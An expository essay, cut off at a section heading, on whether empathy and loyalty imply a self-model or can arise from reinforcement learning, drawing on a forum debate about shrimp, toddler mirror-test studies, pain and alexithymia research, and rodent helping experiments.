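# Whether empathy and loyalty come from self-modelling or from reinforcement learning

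## The argument from empathy to self-awareness, and the reply

Empathy can mean catching another creature's fear, wanting to relieve its pain, or working out from its situation what it must feel or want. Humans do all of this, and biologists report parts of it in apes, dogs, ravens and rats.

According to a long-standing idea in psychology, a creature understands another's pain by drawing on whatever it uses to represent its own, so empathy grows out of self-awareness. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2025) traces this idea to the psychologist Gordon Gallup. If this idea is right, empathy in an animal or a machine is some reason to think that it has a self-model, meaning an internal representation of its own body, states or mind that it uses for prediction or control. The opposing idea is that evolution, or learning from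 reward among creatures that have to live with one another, can produce empathy and loyalty directly, without a self-model. The answer matters to people who decide which animals' welfare to fund, and some of them have set out both sides briefly and clearly in an argument with one another.

### An argument about shrimp

In 2023 Mikhail Samin posted *It's OK to eat shrimp* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where some readers want to direct charitable effort toward helping shrimp. Samin, who says in the post that he is not a biologist, thought these readers were relying on bad evidence. They had cited pain receptors, attempts to escape, and animals that weigh a harm against a benefit, and he argued that reinforcement learning explains all of these.

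Reinforcement learning means changing behaviour to obtain more reward over time. An agent acts, receives a reward (a number, which may be negative) and adjusts itself to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Textbooks usually write the total it tries to increase as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The reward function, which is set before any learning, determines what counts as reward. Engineers write it for a program, and evolution provides it for a rat. Nothing in the sum describes the agent itself, and even simple neural networks learn to avoid penalties this way. Samin adds that they can learn to do so within a single episode, from a penalty just received, without further changes to their internal connections.

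Reinforcement learning can also account for trade-offs. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) describe an experiment in which rats had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugar solution. The rats put up with more cold when the solution was sweeter. They take this as evidence that rats weigh different things in a common currency, and treat whether rats experience that currency as a separate question. A reinforcement learner that adds up rewards and penalties on one scale would behave the same way.

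Samin treated empathy differently. When asked for a test that would bear on whether fish have experiences, he proposed scanning a fish's brain for signs of empathy, and promised to stop eating any fish that showed them. He did not think a positive result would prove anything, but he guessed that whatever evolutionary function subjective experience serves, it goes along with empathy. He saw no such link with pain avoidance.

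Jackson Wagner replied in the comments on *It's OK to eat shrimp* that one could build a wholly mechanical system that displays signs of empathy. Fish, he wrote, might simply have an inborn habit of protecting one another by swimming in schools, while a solitary animal such as an octopus might have a rich inner life and no social instincts at all. Samin accepted that either experience or empathy could exist without the other. Wagner then conceded that social feelings, unlike pain avoidance, give indirect evidence of self-awareness, by which he meant "modeling stuff about yourself". He partly withdrew this in a parenthesis, suggesting that a sophisticated enough learner, interacting with other learners in a virtual evolutionary landscape, might also develop loyalty and empathy. He noted that even mice and rats show sophisticated social behaviour.

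That parenthesis is the best objection in the thread, but Samin's next reply didn't address it. Samin had discounted pain avoidance as evidence of self-awareness because a reward learner would show it anyway. If reward learners who live among other reward learners would show empathy anyway, then Samin should discount empathy for the same reason.

The mice and rats support Wagner's case less than he seems to intend. They count against the link between empathy and self-modelling only if they lack a self-model, and he gives no reason to think this is so. Having a small brain doesn't show that an animal lacks one. His remark does establish that the disagreement is about how often, and by what means, social feeling arises in creatures that do not model themselves.

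### The argument, step by step

Neither man wrote the argument out in full. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this.

1. A creature that learns from reward will avoid harm and seek benefit whether or not it represents itself. So avoiding pain is poor evidence of a self-model.
2. Empathy takes more. The creature has to get from outward signs, such as a cry or a posture, to the state the other is in.
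3. It already has circuits that represent its own states, and the easiest way to understand the other is to run those circuits on the other's situation.
4. Circuits that represent a creature's own states are a self-model, or part of one.
5. So a creature that shows empathy probably has a self-model.
6. A creature with a self-model probably has subjective experience.

Wagner and Samin both accept the first step. Wagner's schooling fish count against the second, since a fish can stay close to its neighbours without working out anything about how they feel. His virtual learners count against the third. There might be many ways to get from hearing another's cry to helping, and a learner will settle on whichever is rewarded, whether or not it involves the learner's own feelings.

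The fourth step raises a real difficulty, although it looks like a matter of definition. Suppose that an animal's own pain circuits become active when it hears another squeal. If the animal cannot tell this from pain of its own, it represents pain, but it hardly represents itself as the creature in pain or the other as someone else. For that it needs a self–other distinction, which means keeping track of whether a state it represents is its own or another's. Researchers would therefore need to look in the brain for a label that marks whose state it is, as well as for shared circuits.

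### Experience is a separate matter

Neither man relies on the sixth step, though it would matter most for shrimp. Wagner thought Samin was equating having a self-model with having experience, which Samin denied. Samin says that experience, which he calls "qualia", is just the experience of information and doesn't require a self-model, though he expects the two have gone together on Earth so far. He also accepts that a creature might model others with the same circuits it uses to model itself and still experience nothing.

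Wagner goes further and leans towards panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is widespread in nature. He suspects that even a program that sorts images has isolated bits of visual experience. He thinks a fish probably suffers without knowing that it is a fish or that it suffers, which he calls "suffering happening nowhere", and he doubts that such suffering matters much. Samin thinks extreme pain would matter even in a creature incapable of reflection, but that fish feel none. Both eat fish, but for incompatible reasons, so a discovery about whether fish model themselves would affect their views differently.

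Samin's favourite evidence of experience is talk, because a being that describes experience without having picked up the description from others very likely has it. For animals that cannot talk, *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2023) compares two rules of thumb. Cognitive parsimony favours the simplest mental machinery that explains the behaviour, which need not include feelings in a mouse. Evolutionary parsimony favours similar explanations for similar behaviour in closely related species, so the mouse probably has something like our feelings. One of Samin's critics in the thread also appealed to kinship, objecting that otherwise we have to invent an "ersatz pain" that works like pain but is not felt. Samin replied that reward learning is simpler than experience and far better understood.

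Neither rule gives a self-model any special role. We can apply both to a limping dog without knowing whether it recognises itself in a mirror. Birch and colleagues likewise treat selfhood as only one of five dimensions along which conscious experience varies between species, alongside richness of perception, richness of good and bad feeling, unity at a time and continuity over time. Keysers and Gazzola remain agnostic about what rodents feel, and the evidence they review hardly justifies a firmer conclusion. Showing that an empathic animal has a self-model would settle step 5 for that animal but leave step 6 about as uncertain as before.

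### Reward learning and self-models are not rivals

Reinforcement learning is a way of acquiring behaviour, whereas a self-model is a representation that a system may contain once it has acquired the behaviour. They are therefore different kinds of explanation, and a system can have both. A robot that learns to walk by trial and reward, for example, may also come to predict where its own legs will be. But a reward learner that has only memorised which action is rewarded in each situation has no self-model, and an animal could inherit a crude self-model without learning it during its lifetime.

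Wagner's scenario is therefore open to two readings. His learners may become empathic by picking up cues and habits that are rewarded, without ever representing themselves. Or learning in company may lead them to empathy by pushing them to build self-models, because an agent that can predict its own hunger has most of what it needs to predict its neighbour's. In the second case, reinforcement learning explains where the empathy came from, and the inference from empathy to a self-model still holds. To decide between the two readings, researchers have to look inside the agents or build agents that cannot form self-models, because trained agents could help each other in either case.

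If an engineer includes a neighbour's welfare in an agent's reward function, the agent will help its neighbour, but this shows only that it is good at collecting reward. Evolution may have given animals a similar reward. Empathy would then have originated without a self-model, but its origin would be the reward function, and learning would only have found behaviour that earns the reward.

### Three forms of empathy, and loyalty

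Much of the disagreement about animals comes from the word "empathy". *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* (2025) reports that more than a century of research has produced no consensus on what the word means or how to measure it. *Empathy During Crises* (2025) summarises the primatologist Frans de Waal's division of empathy into three, which works well enough.

**Emotional contagion** is taking on another's emotional state, whether or not one knows that the state is the other's. Keysers and Gazzola point out that an animal can be frightened by a companion's squeaks without recognising their source. They reserve "empathy" for cases in which a creature feels what another feels and knows that it feels this on the other's behalf. In the wider usage, contagion is the simplest form of empathy and the one that depends least on a self-model.

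**Empathic concern** is the motivation to improve another's state. It does not require sharing that state. One can, for example, want to calm an angry friend without being angry. **Perspective-taking** is working out what another feels, wants or knows from their situation. It is not inherently kind, since swindlers need it too.

All three differ from a reflex. A social emotion is an internal state, set off by another individual's condition or conduct, that changes motivation across many behaviours. An animal that is afraid because its companion is afraid may freeze, hide or run, depending on its surroundings. An animal with only a single fixed response has no social emotion in this sense, even if that response helps its neighbours.

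Wagner mentioned loyalty together with empathy, but the two are different. **Loyalty** is a preference for a particular individual or group that persists when alternatives are available or when keeping it has disadvantages. It requires some way of telling the favoured party from others, perhaps by smell, but it does not obviously require any grasp of what that party feels. An animal might comfort every stranger it meets without preferring any of them, or stay with one partner for life and ignore that partner's distress. Even if the argument from reused circuits holds for empathy, it gives no direct reason to expect a self-model in a loyal animal.

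### Four grades of self-model

The term "self-model" also covers several grades of model, the lowest of which is a body model. Birch and colleagues observe that an animal that moves must distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from those caused by changes in the world. This takes at least a rough internal model of what its body is doing, which they think a wide range of animals may have.

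The next grade is a model of one's own needs and feelings. A creature has such a model when something inside it represents a need and it uses that representation to predict or choose, for example by leaving food uneaten now because it will be hungrier later. Having the need is not enough, since a wilting plant needs water but does not represent that need. Step 3 of the argument requires this grade, because a creature must have a representation of hunger before it can apply it to another.

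A higher grade of self-awareness is recognizing oneself as an individual, one lasting body among others. Birch and colleagues consider this a plausible requirement for mirror self-recognition, in which an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on its body that it cannot see directly. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) defends the test by arguing that associative learning can't easily explain why animals that pass reach for the mark smoothly, without training or trial and error. The highest grade is thinking about one's own thoughts, such as noticing that one is unsure. Researchers have reported this in a few animals, but the same paper notes that some researchers explain those reports by associative learning too.

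De Waal, in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), argues against sorting animals into those that have a self-concept and those that don't. His scale has high and low levels but no zero, because every animal needs some self-concept to get by. If he is right, every animal has a self-model, empathic or not, so asking whether an empathic animal has one is informative only if the question specifies a grade. The reuse argument mainly concerns the second grade, while mirror tests bear mainly on the third, so an animal that fails a mirror test may still have the self-model that the reuse argument requires.

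### Why "Are rats empathic?" is a poor question

Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, propose to stop asking whether an animal has empathy and to draw up a profile instead. They begin with the minimal condition that one agent registers another's affective state in some way and that its behaviour is directly related to what it has registered. Ants' helping does not meet this condition, because they help nest-mates in a rigid way that does not depend on registering what the other ant feels, if it feels anything. A contagious yawn does not meet it either when it is a response to the movement alone.

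Creatures that meet the condition then receive scores on five dimensions. The score for each dimension is the average of four or five component abilities, each of which the team marks as absent (0), weakly present (2) or strongly present (4). Humans, unlike rats, score 4 on every dimension.

| Dimension | Component scores for rats | Rat average |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the other's affective state | motor mimicry 2, sensitivity to good and bad feeling 4, basic emotions 2, complex emotions 0 | 2.0 |
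| Registering the other's situation | agents versus objects 2, goals 2, relationships 0, group rules 0, past and future 2 | 1.2 |
| Cognitive perspective-taking | what another can see 2, how it looks to them 0, attention 0, preferences 0, beliefs 0 | 0.4 |
| Behavioural flexibility | inhibitory control 4, reversal learning 4, problem solving 4, tool use 2, social learning 2 | 3.2 |
| Social coordination | synchronising 2, cooperation 2, consolation 4, reciprocity 2, costly helping 2 | 2.4 |

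Newen and colleagues say that rats can act empathically. They require an intermediate level of at least one of the three kinds of registering, along with intermediate levels of flexibility and social coordination. Rats and humans both meet this standard, even though rats score 0.4 on perspective-taking and humans score 4. The team complains that the long dispute over rats that free trapped companions has swung between a romantic reading, in which rats care as people do, and a killjoy one, in which they only want company. Their profile of rats leads to a testable prediction between these two, that rats should respond well when the other's distress is plain to see or hear, and badly when helping depends on what the other believes or prefers.

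The scores are also evidence against ranking the forms of empathy in a hierarchy. The best-known hierarchy is the "Russian doll" model of de Waal and Stephanie Preston, with contagion at the core, concern and consolation around it, and perspective-taking and targeted helping outermost. Rats seem to have targeted helping with hardly any perspective-taking, and psychopaths have perspective-taking with little concern. Preston and others reply that people with narcissistic disorders can still share feelings and are merely less inclined to. Newen and colleagues accept this observation but maintain their objection. The dispute matters here because a hierarchy would let us infer shared feeling from perspective-taking, whereas if the forms can occur separately, each needs its own evidence.

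The team rated the evidence on rodents as absent or very weak for four of the five perspective-taking abilities, so the score of 0.4 reflects a lack of experiments as much as a lack of ability. The team also gave self–other distinction no dimension of its own, because nearly every ability on the list, apart from simple synchronising, already involves it to some degree. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a comparison between species, but it makes the profile poorly suited to the argument from empathy to self-models. An animal that scores well does so partly by telling itself from others, so inferring that ability from its high score would be circular.

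### How much should empathy raise the odds?

Put as a matter of probability, Samin's and Wagner's disagreement comes down to one number. The figures below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let S stand for "has a self-model" of some stated grade and E for "shows empathy" of some stated form. Bayes' theorem gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)].

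How strongly empathy indicates a self-model depends on how common empathy is among species without one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 imaginary species have a self-model, so the prior is 20%, and that 90% of those 200, or 180, show empathy. If 60% of the other 800 also show empathy, that adds 480, and 180 of the 660 empathic species, or about 27%, have a self-model. Observing empathy has then raised the estimate only from 20% to 27%. If just 9% of the other 800 show empathy, that adds 72, and 180 of the 252 empathic species, or about 71%, have a self-model.

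Only the second likelihood, P(E | not S), changed. Samin objects, in effect, that the two likelihoods are close for pain avoidance, because any reward learner avoids pain. Wagner's parenthetical remark suggests that P(E | not S) may be high for empathy too.

The octopus is a reason to be a little suspicious of the first likelihood too, the 90% chance that a self-modelling species shows empathy. If many self-modelling species live alone and have no use for empathy, that figure is far too high. If it were 30%, and the chance for species that don't model themselves stayed at 9%, a lack of empathy would be very weak evidence against self-modelling, lowering its probability only from 20% to about 16%.

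Samin remarks in the thread that indicators of experience are correlated, and indicators of self-modelling surely are too. A single mechanism may cause a rat to both groom a hurt companion and huddle with it, and anyone who counts the two behaviours as independent evidence of self-modelling will be overconfident.

Most of the evidence from animals and artificial agents bears on P(E | not S). A simulated agent that comes to help others, and that provably contains no self-model, shows that the figure is above zero for that kind of helping. It does not show that the figure is 60% among animals, which have different brains and evolved under different pressures. Cases in which a self-model is missing, immature or damaged can provide better evidence about animals. The figure should go up if empathy survives in those cases, and down if empathy fails only there.

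## Toddlers at the mirror and adults who feel no pain

Toddlers have an immature self-model. In Western countries, most start to recognise themselves in a mirror between 18 and 24 months, and many start to comfort people who are upset at around the same age. If comforting others requires self-recognition, children who do not yet recognise themselves should show emotional contagion at most. Some adults have never felt pain and others have trouble telling what they feel, so researchers can test whether they have a matching gap in their empathy.

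### Gallup's thesis and the mark test

Gallup (1977), in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it. People can direct their attention outward to the world or inward to themselves, and he identified inward attention with self-awareness. *Is self‐awareness necessary to have a theory of mind?* (Calmette and Meunier, 2024), a review of the evidence, reports that Gallup later proposed, some forty years ago, that theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, requires self-awareness. On this view, which follows the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, an individual works out what another is going through by monitoring its own mental states in similar circumstances, so knowing what others feel is a by-product of knowing what one feels oneself.

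According to the thesis, a creature must be able to notice fear in itself before it can attribute fear to a companion, though it could be self-aware and still indifferent to everyone else. Testing this requires a measure of self-awareness that does not rely on speech, and Gallup had already devised one for chimpanzees.

Gallup left each chimpanzee with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the animals bobbed at the reflection and threatened it, as they would a stranger. After two or three days they were using it to groom places they could not otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no smell or feel. Once awake, the chimpanzees touched the marked places more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Chimpanzees that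 had never seen a mirror ignored the marks, and so did the monkeys he tested.

An adult secretly dabs rouge or eye shadow on a child's face. The child passes the mirror test if she touches the spot on her own face rather than on the mirror. Children who fail often treat the reflection as a playmate, offering it toys or looking for it behind the mirror.

### The broken teddy bear and the broken spoon

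Doris Bischof-Köhler, a psychologist at the University of Zürich, expected mirror recognition and empathy to emerge together. Her reasoning rests on a distinction that the University of Basel's *Reflections in the Mirror and the Mind* traces to William James, between the "I" that feels and acts and the "Me" that one can look at and describe. A child who has grasped that she is also a "Me" knows that her feelings go with a body that others can see. She can then assume that the other people she sees have feelings like hers, and what happens to them affects her almost as if it had happened to her. The same understanding of herself as one person among others lets her recognize the feeling as theirs, where otherwise she could catch it without knowing whose it was.

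She describes her first experiments in a chapter of Lamb and Keller's *Infant Development* (1991). After a pilot with 17 children, the main study tested 36 children aged 16 to 24 months from middle-class families in Zürich. Each child spent half an hour getting to know an adult playmate, a woman, and took the mark test in the same visit. On another day the woman brought a teddy bear, and its arm came off after about twenty minutes of play. She sobbed quietly for two and a half minutes and said once that her teddy was broken, while the bear and its arm lay on the floor between them. One student ran the mark test and another ran the teddy test, and neither knew the other's results until both had finished scoring.

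Eighteen children helped by trying to mend the bear, offering the woman another toy, fetching their mothers or repeatedly drawing their mothers' attention to her. Ten, whom Bischof-Köhler called perplexed, stopped playing and stared at the woman but did nothing. Eight soon went back to playing, and two of these marched about shouting. All 18 helpers had passed the mark test or named their reflection, while 14 of the other children had done neither.

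She repeated the study with a different mishap and published it in the *Zeitschrift für Psychologie* (1994). Thirty-six children aged 14 to 22 months ate curd cheese with the playmate, whose spoon broke. A spare spoon lay within the child's reach. The change answered the objection that a child might mend the bear only to restart the game, since a child could carry on eating after the playmate's spoon broke. Eleven children helped, the youngest of them 15 months old, and again all of them had found the mark on their own face. One child, whose mother pointed out the spare spoon, gave the woman his own and ate with the spare.

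| Child's reaction | Teddy: recognised self | Teddy: did not | Spoon: recognised self | Spoon: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Perplexed | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Became upset and sought comfort | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The second study fits her theory less well than the first. She had expected contagion mainly in children who did not recognise themselves, but three of the four children who broke down in tears or ran to their mothers had found the mark. She suggests that even children who can distinguish self from other may fail to do so under strain. That may well be true, since adults panic in crowds, but it means that one such failure is poor evidence that a child lacks the ability.

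The perplexed children are a bigger problem. Bischof-Köhler counted them as not empathic in the teddy study but as probably empathic in the spoon study, because they stopped eating though nothing prevented them from continuing, and some began a helpful movement and abandoned it. The change barely affects the correlation, which is about 0.60 under the old rule and 0.61 under the new one. But it does affect the claim that empathy requires self-recognition, because three of the perplexed children had not found the mark. Two of them avoided the mirror so persistently that they may never have noticed the mark. Even so, it is safer to conclude from the two studies that no child helped without recognising herself than that no child felt for the woman without doing so.

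### Whether age explains the link

Older toddlers do better at almost everything, so mirror recognition and helping could go together merely because both improve with age. In the teddy study the correlation between them was 0.80. Helping correlated 0.59 with age and mirror recognition 0.63. The correlation that remains among children of the same age is

(0.80 − 0.59 × 0.63) ÷ √[(1 − 0.59²) × (1 − 0.63²)] ≈ 0.68.

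In the spoon study, the same correction lowers the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.55. So the link remains, and those are large correlations in samples of 36 children.

Removing the effect of age does not remove the effect of maturity, because two 18-month-olds can differ a great deal in how well they talk, plan and imagine things that are not in front of them. Bischof-Köhler holds that self-recognition and empathy both depend on mental imagery, which begins around the middle of the second year. A child with better imagery might therefore pass both tests even if recognising herself contributed nothing to her concern for the woman. A stronger study would follow the same children from month to month, also measure their language and imagination, and check whether self-recognition always appears before empathy.

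A 1992 study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues followed children over time and found a link between self-recognition and empathy at 24 months but not at 18. Bischof-Köhler gives this little weight because nearly all two-year-olds recognise themselves and the mark test was only one of the five tasks the team used. Her first point is a reason to distrust the positive result at 24 months, but it does not explain the missing link at 18 months. Children differ most in self-recognition at that age, so a real link should be easiest to find then, though the use of five tasks may have obscured it.

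Her own measure also has a weakness, because it counted children as empathic only if they did something for a woman they had met once before. *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy* reports ratings of 33 infants who watched their mother and a stranger pretend to be in distress, on a scale where 2 means a slight response. The infants showed nearly as much concern for the stranger (3.06) as for their mother (3.24), but their helpful behaviour fell from 2.73 for the mother to 1.70 for the stranger. Infants can evidently be concerned about a stranger and do little to help. A test based on helping will miss such children, and if self-recognition comes with greater general competence, it will miss more of them among children who fail the mark test.

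### Concern in the first year

Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* recounts that infants respond differently to recordings of their own crying and of another infant's, which counts against the psychoanalytic explanation that they cannot yet tell themselves from others. It also reports that Maayan Davidov and colleagues detected concern for people in distress by three months of age, more than a year before most children pass the mark test.

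*Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler, 2011) followed 37 infants and recorded how they responded when their mothers pretended to be hurt and when another infant cried. At 8 and 10 months, the infants already showed moderate concern in their faces and voices and seemed to be trying to find out what was wrong. Both responses grew slowly from then on. Helping was rare in the first year and rose steeply in the second, which is when Bischof-Köhler found it. On this evidence, infants feel concern months before they develop the ability to act on it at around 18 months.

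The infants seldom became distressed themselves. If they had merely caught their mother's distress, they should often have cried or sought comfort, but mostly they kept attending to her. A furrowed brow at eight months could still be puzzlement, like that of the children who stared at the broken teddy. *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants* reports that infants too young to talk prefer a character in distress, which is weaker evidence because an infant could prefer a victim without wanting to make the victim feel better.

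*Developing kind emotions in caring environments* notes that some researchers still date empathy to between 18 and 24 months. Part of the disagreement is over whether empathy needs an explicit distinction between self and other or only an implicit one. An infant who responds differently to her own recorded cry already has an implicit distinction, and it may be enough to direct her concern at her mother. The infant studies therefore count against the claim that concern requires knowing oneself as an individual, which the mark test is meant to detect. They don't rule out that concern requires a cruder self-model, because nobody has found infants who lack one.

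Failing the mark test also doesn't show that a child has no concept of herself. For *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (2011), Tanya Broesch and colleagues gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years, and only two touched or removed the mark. Children in rural Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru also passed far less often than children in the United States and Canada. Kenyan five-year-olds very probably know who they are. They may have thought that an adult had put the mark there for a reason, or that they ought to wait for instructions. *The Self Course* points out that people who cannot recognise faces also fail the test, though their self-awareness is intact.

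Such false failures would usually hide a link between self-recognition and empathy rather than create one. Shyness could be an exception, because a shy toddler might not touch her face in front of an unfamiliar researcher or approach a sobbing woman. Bischof-Köhler checked for this and found that helping was not related to closeness to the mother or to willingness to play with the woman.

### Adults who have never felt pain

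People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone without feeling pain. If we understand other people's pain by using our own pain circuits to simulate their situation, people with this condition should be bad at it.

*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) compared twelve adults who feel no pain with people who feel pain normally. The patients gave similar estimates of the pain in situations described in words, and were about as likely to infer pain from a face. But when they watched clips of accidents in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain, they rated the pain lower, their ratings varied more, and they felt less upset. Higher emotional empathy scores went with higher pain estimates among the patients but not in the comparison group.

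As for perspective-taking, a person can learn what hurts others, and roughly how much, without ever having been hurt in that way. The patients have spent their lives hearing people talk about pain and seeing them show it. They judge pain less well when they can go only by the injury itself, where someone who feels pain normally could imagine it. Personal experience thus seems to be one source of information among several. Bischof-Köhler's theory allows for this, since she held that a person can feel for a mourner without having lost a relative, as long as such a loss could matter to that person.

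The evidence on contagion is harder to interpret. In a later brain-scanning study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger and colleagues showed a similarly small group of patients images of others in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are active in healthy people both when they are in pain and when they see others in pain, responded normally. So these regions can respond to someone else's pain even in a person who has never felt bodily pain. They may have little to do with sharing pain, or they may handle unpleasant feelings more generally, in which case the patients may be reusing their own experience of fear, grief and disgust. The studies rule out a strict version of the reuse argument, in which only one's own pain can be used to represent another's, but not a looser version that allows other unpleasant feelings. They do not show that empathy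 can exist without a self-model, because the patients' self-models lack only the sensation of pain.

### Trouble telling what one feels

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. The reuse argument depends on a self-model that covers one's own needs and feelings, and alexithymia is closer to a defect in that model than insensitivity to pain is. Alexithymia is also common among autistic people, so its effects are easily confused with those of autism.

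Giorgia Silani, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2008) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to judge their own feelings about unpleasant pictures, and found that those with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the anterior insula. *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism* (Bird, Silani and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults, taken while another person received painful shocks. Coloured signals showed who was about to be shocked, so participants did not have to read faces. In both groups, participants with more alexithymia had weaker responses to the other person's pain in the left anterior insula. Autism made no further difference after the researchers accounted for alexithymia.

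We would expect this result if self-knowledge and shared feeling were linked, but it is only a correlation. Both difficulties could come from an insula that responds weakly to everything unpleasant. A weak insula signal also doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern, and alexithymia questionnaires rely on people to report feelings they have trouble identifying.

The study provides less evidence about perspective-taking, but it does distinguish autism from alexithymia. Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others think. If those without alexithymia still respond to others' pain as strongly as anyone, then sharing a feeling does not depend on being good at working out what others think.

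### Painkillers with no drug in them

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain is grounded in self pain*, Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) went beyond correlation by changing people's own pain and measuring the effect on their empathy. Some of their 102 volunteers took an inert pill that they believed was a painkiller. Those for whom it worked felt less pain from electric shocks and reported less empathy for another person who received shocks. Their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex also responded less.

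The placebo pill might have changed how people used the rating scale, or made them think less about pain in general. To test this, the team ran a second experiment with 50 people and gave some of them naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors the body's own opioids act on. Naltrexone abolished the placebo's effect on the volunteers' own pain and brought their empathy back towards normal. A change in how people used the scale would not obviously depend on opioid receptors, so a mechanism shared by pain and empathy is the better explanation.

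Of the adult studies, this is the best evidence that sharing another person's pain draws on the system that produces one's own. It doesn't show that perspective-taking also draws on that system, because the volunteers still knew that the other person was getting shocks and that shocks hurt, but how much this affected them changed. The result is consistent with the studies of people who have never felt pain, since healthy people may ordinarily rely on that system even if others can manage without it.

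### Having a feeling and thinking about it

The placebo and alexithymia results support different claims. The placebo altered a feeling, whereas alexithymia is a difficulty in knowing what one feels. A creature could use its own distress to respond to another's without noticing that distress. It would be reusing its own circuits, as in step 3 of the argument from empathy to self-models, but would lack the self-awareness required by Gallup's thesis.

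In *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, philosophers Mark Rowlands and Susana Monsó think that people overlook this possibility out of habit. They call the habit "premature meta-articulation", which means explaining a mental state by a thought about that state when no such thought is needed. Their clearest example is surprise. Donald Davidson argued that to be surprised, someone must believe that their earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief and, he thought, language. Rowlands and Monsó describe a dog that trots out onto the patio, sees a large bullfrog and freezes for half a minute. The dog doesn't have to think about its expectations to be surprised, because it needs only a mechanism that detects a mismatch between what it expected and what is there.

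Rowlands and Monsó treat empathy the same way. They reject the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that one cannot respond properly to another's pain without believing that the other is in pain. They cite an experiment from the 1960s in which monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. One monkey went twelve days without eating. They argue that if this monkey was distressed at the other's suffering, and others' suffering reliably distresses it, then its motive can be a form of concern even if it never judges that the other is suffering or that suffering is bad. Finding the screams unpleasant doesn't prove that the monkey was selfish either, because parents also find their own children's screams unpleasant, and this is part of caring about them.

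What makes the monkey's distress about the other monkey, rather than just caused by it? Rowlands and Monsó assume that the distress is directed at the other's suffering and leave it to experiments to establish what moved the monkey. Distress about another animal requires some self–other distinction, but this could be as simple as locating the trouble in the animal that is screaming. Infants who watch their mother's face instead of crying may be doing only that.

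Their argument also bears on whether animals can suffer. On one theory of consciousness, a pain becomes conscious only when its owner has a thought about it, so an animal that cannot think about its own states would feel no pain. Rowlands and Monsó ask whether this thought is itself conscious. If it is, the theory has assumed what it was meant to explain, and if it isn't, they see no way for it to make the pain conscious. Defenders of the theory would reply that an unconscious thought can make a pain conscious. But if Rowlands and Monsó are right, an animal's lack of self-awareness in Gallup's sense is no evidence that it cannot suffer.

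### What Gallup can still claim

Gallup can accept most of this, because his thesis is about cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking. A newborn that cries when another newborn cries isn't attributing feelings to anyone. An eight-month-old who looks worried when her mother winces may be responding to the wince itself. If contagion and simple concern don't require thoughts about feelings, finding them in creatures without self-awareness doesn't refute a claim about attributing feelings.

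This narrower thesis better fits the ages at which children develop these abilities. In *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had 18- and 25-month-olds watch one adult take or destroy another's possessions while the victim showed no emotion. The children looked more concerned, and later did more for the victim, than when the first adult had done something similar but harmless. Because the victim showed no distress, the children must have responded to what had happened to her. They were at or past the age at which Western toddlers begin to pass the mark test, but the experiment does not show that self-recognition enabled their response.

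Evidence from later ages is less clear. Children recognise themselves in a mirror long before they can pass tests of whether they understand another person's false belief. Gallup can accept that, since he claims only that self-awareness is necessary for theory of mind. But *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* also cites adults who cannot recognise themselves in a mirror because of brain damage and whose theory of mind is unimpaired. Gallup could answer that these patients are still self-aware and have lost only the ability to recognise a reflection. This is plausible, but it implies that failure at the mirror is not evidence that self-awareness is missing, and Bischof-Köhler relied mainly on toddlers who failed at the mirror.

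A decisive counterexample would be someone who can work out from a situation what another person feels but is completely unable to monitor their own feelings. People with alexithymia only have difficulty monitoring their feelings, so they do not settle the matter. The restriction also makes the thesis less useful for judging animals. An animal that becomes afraid because its companion is, or tries to relieve its companion's pain, shows no sign of self-awareness in Gallup's sense unless it also works out what the companion feels. The scan for signs of empathy that Samin proposed for fish would have to detect perspective-taking, not just an overlap between a fish's responses to its own distress and to another's.

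## Rats that free trapped companions and mice that revive unconscious ones

Jackson Wagner pointed to the sophisticated social behaviour of mice and rats but gave no example. The best-known example is a rat that opens a trap and lets another rat out. If it does this to relieve its companion's distress, it has empathic concern, and we can ask whether that concern depends on a self-model. If it only wants company or likes the trap, there is no empathy to explain. Psychologists have disagreed about the rat's motive since 2011.

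### The trapped cagemate

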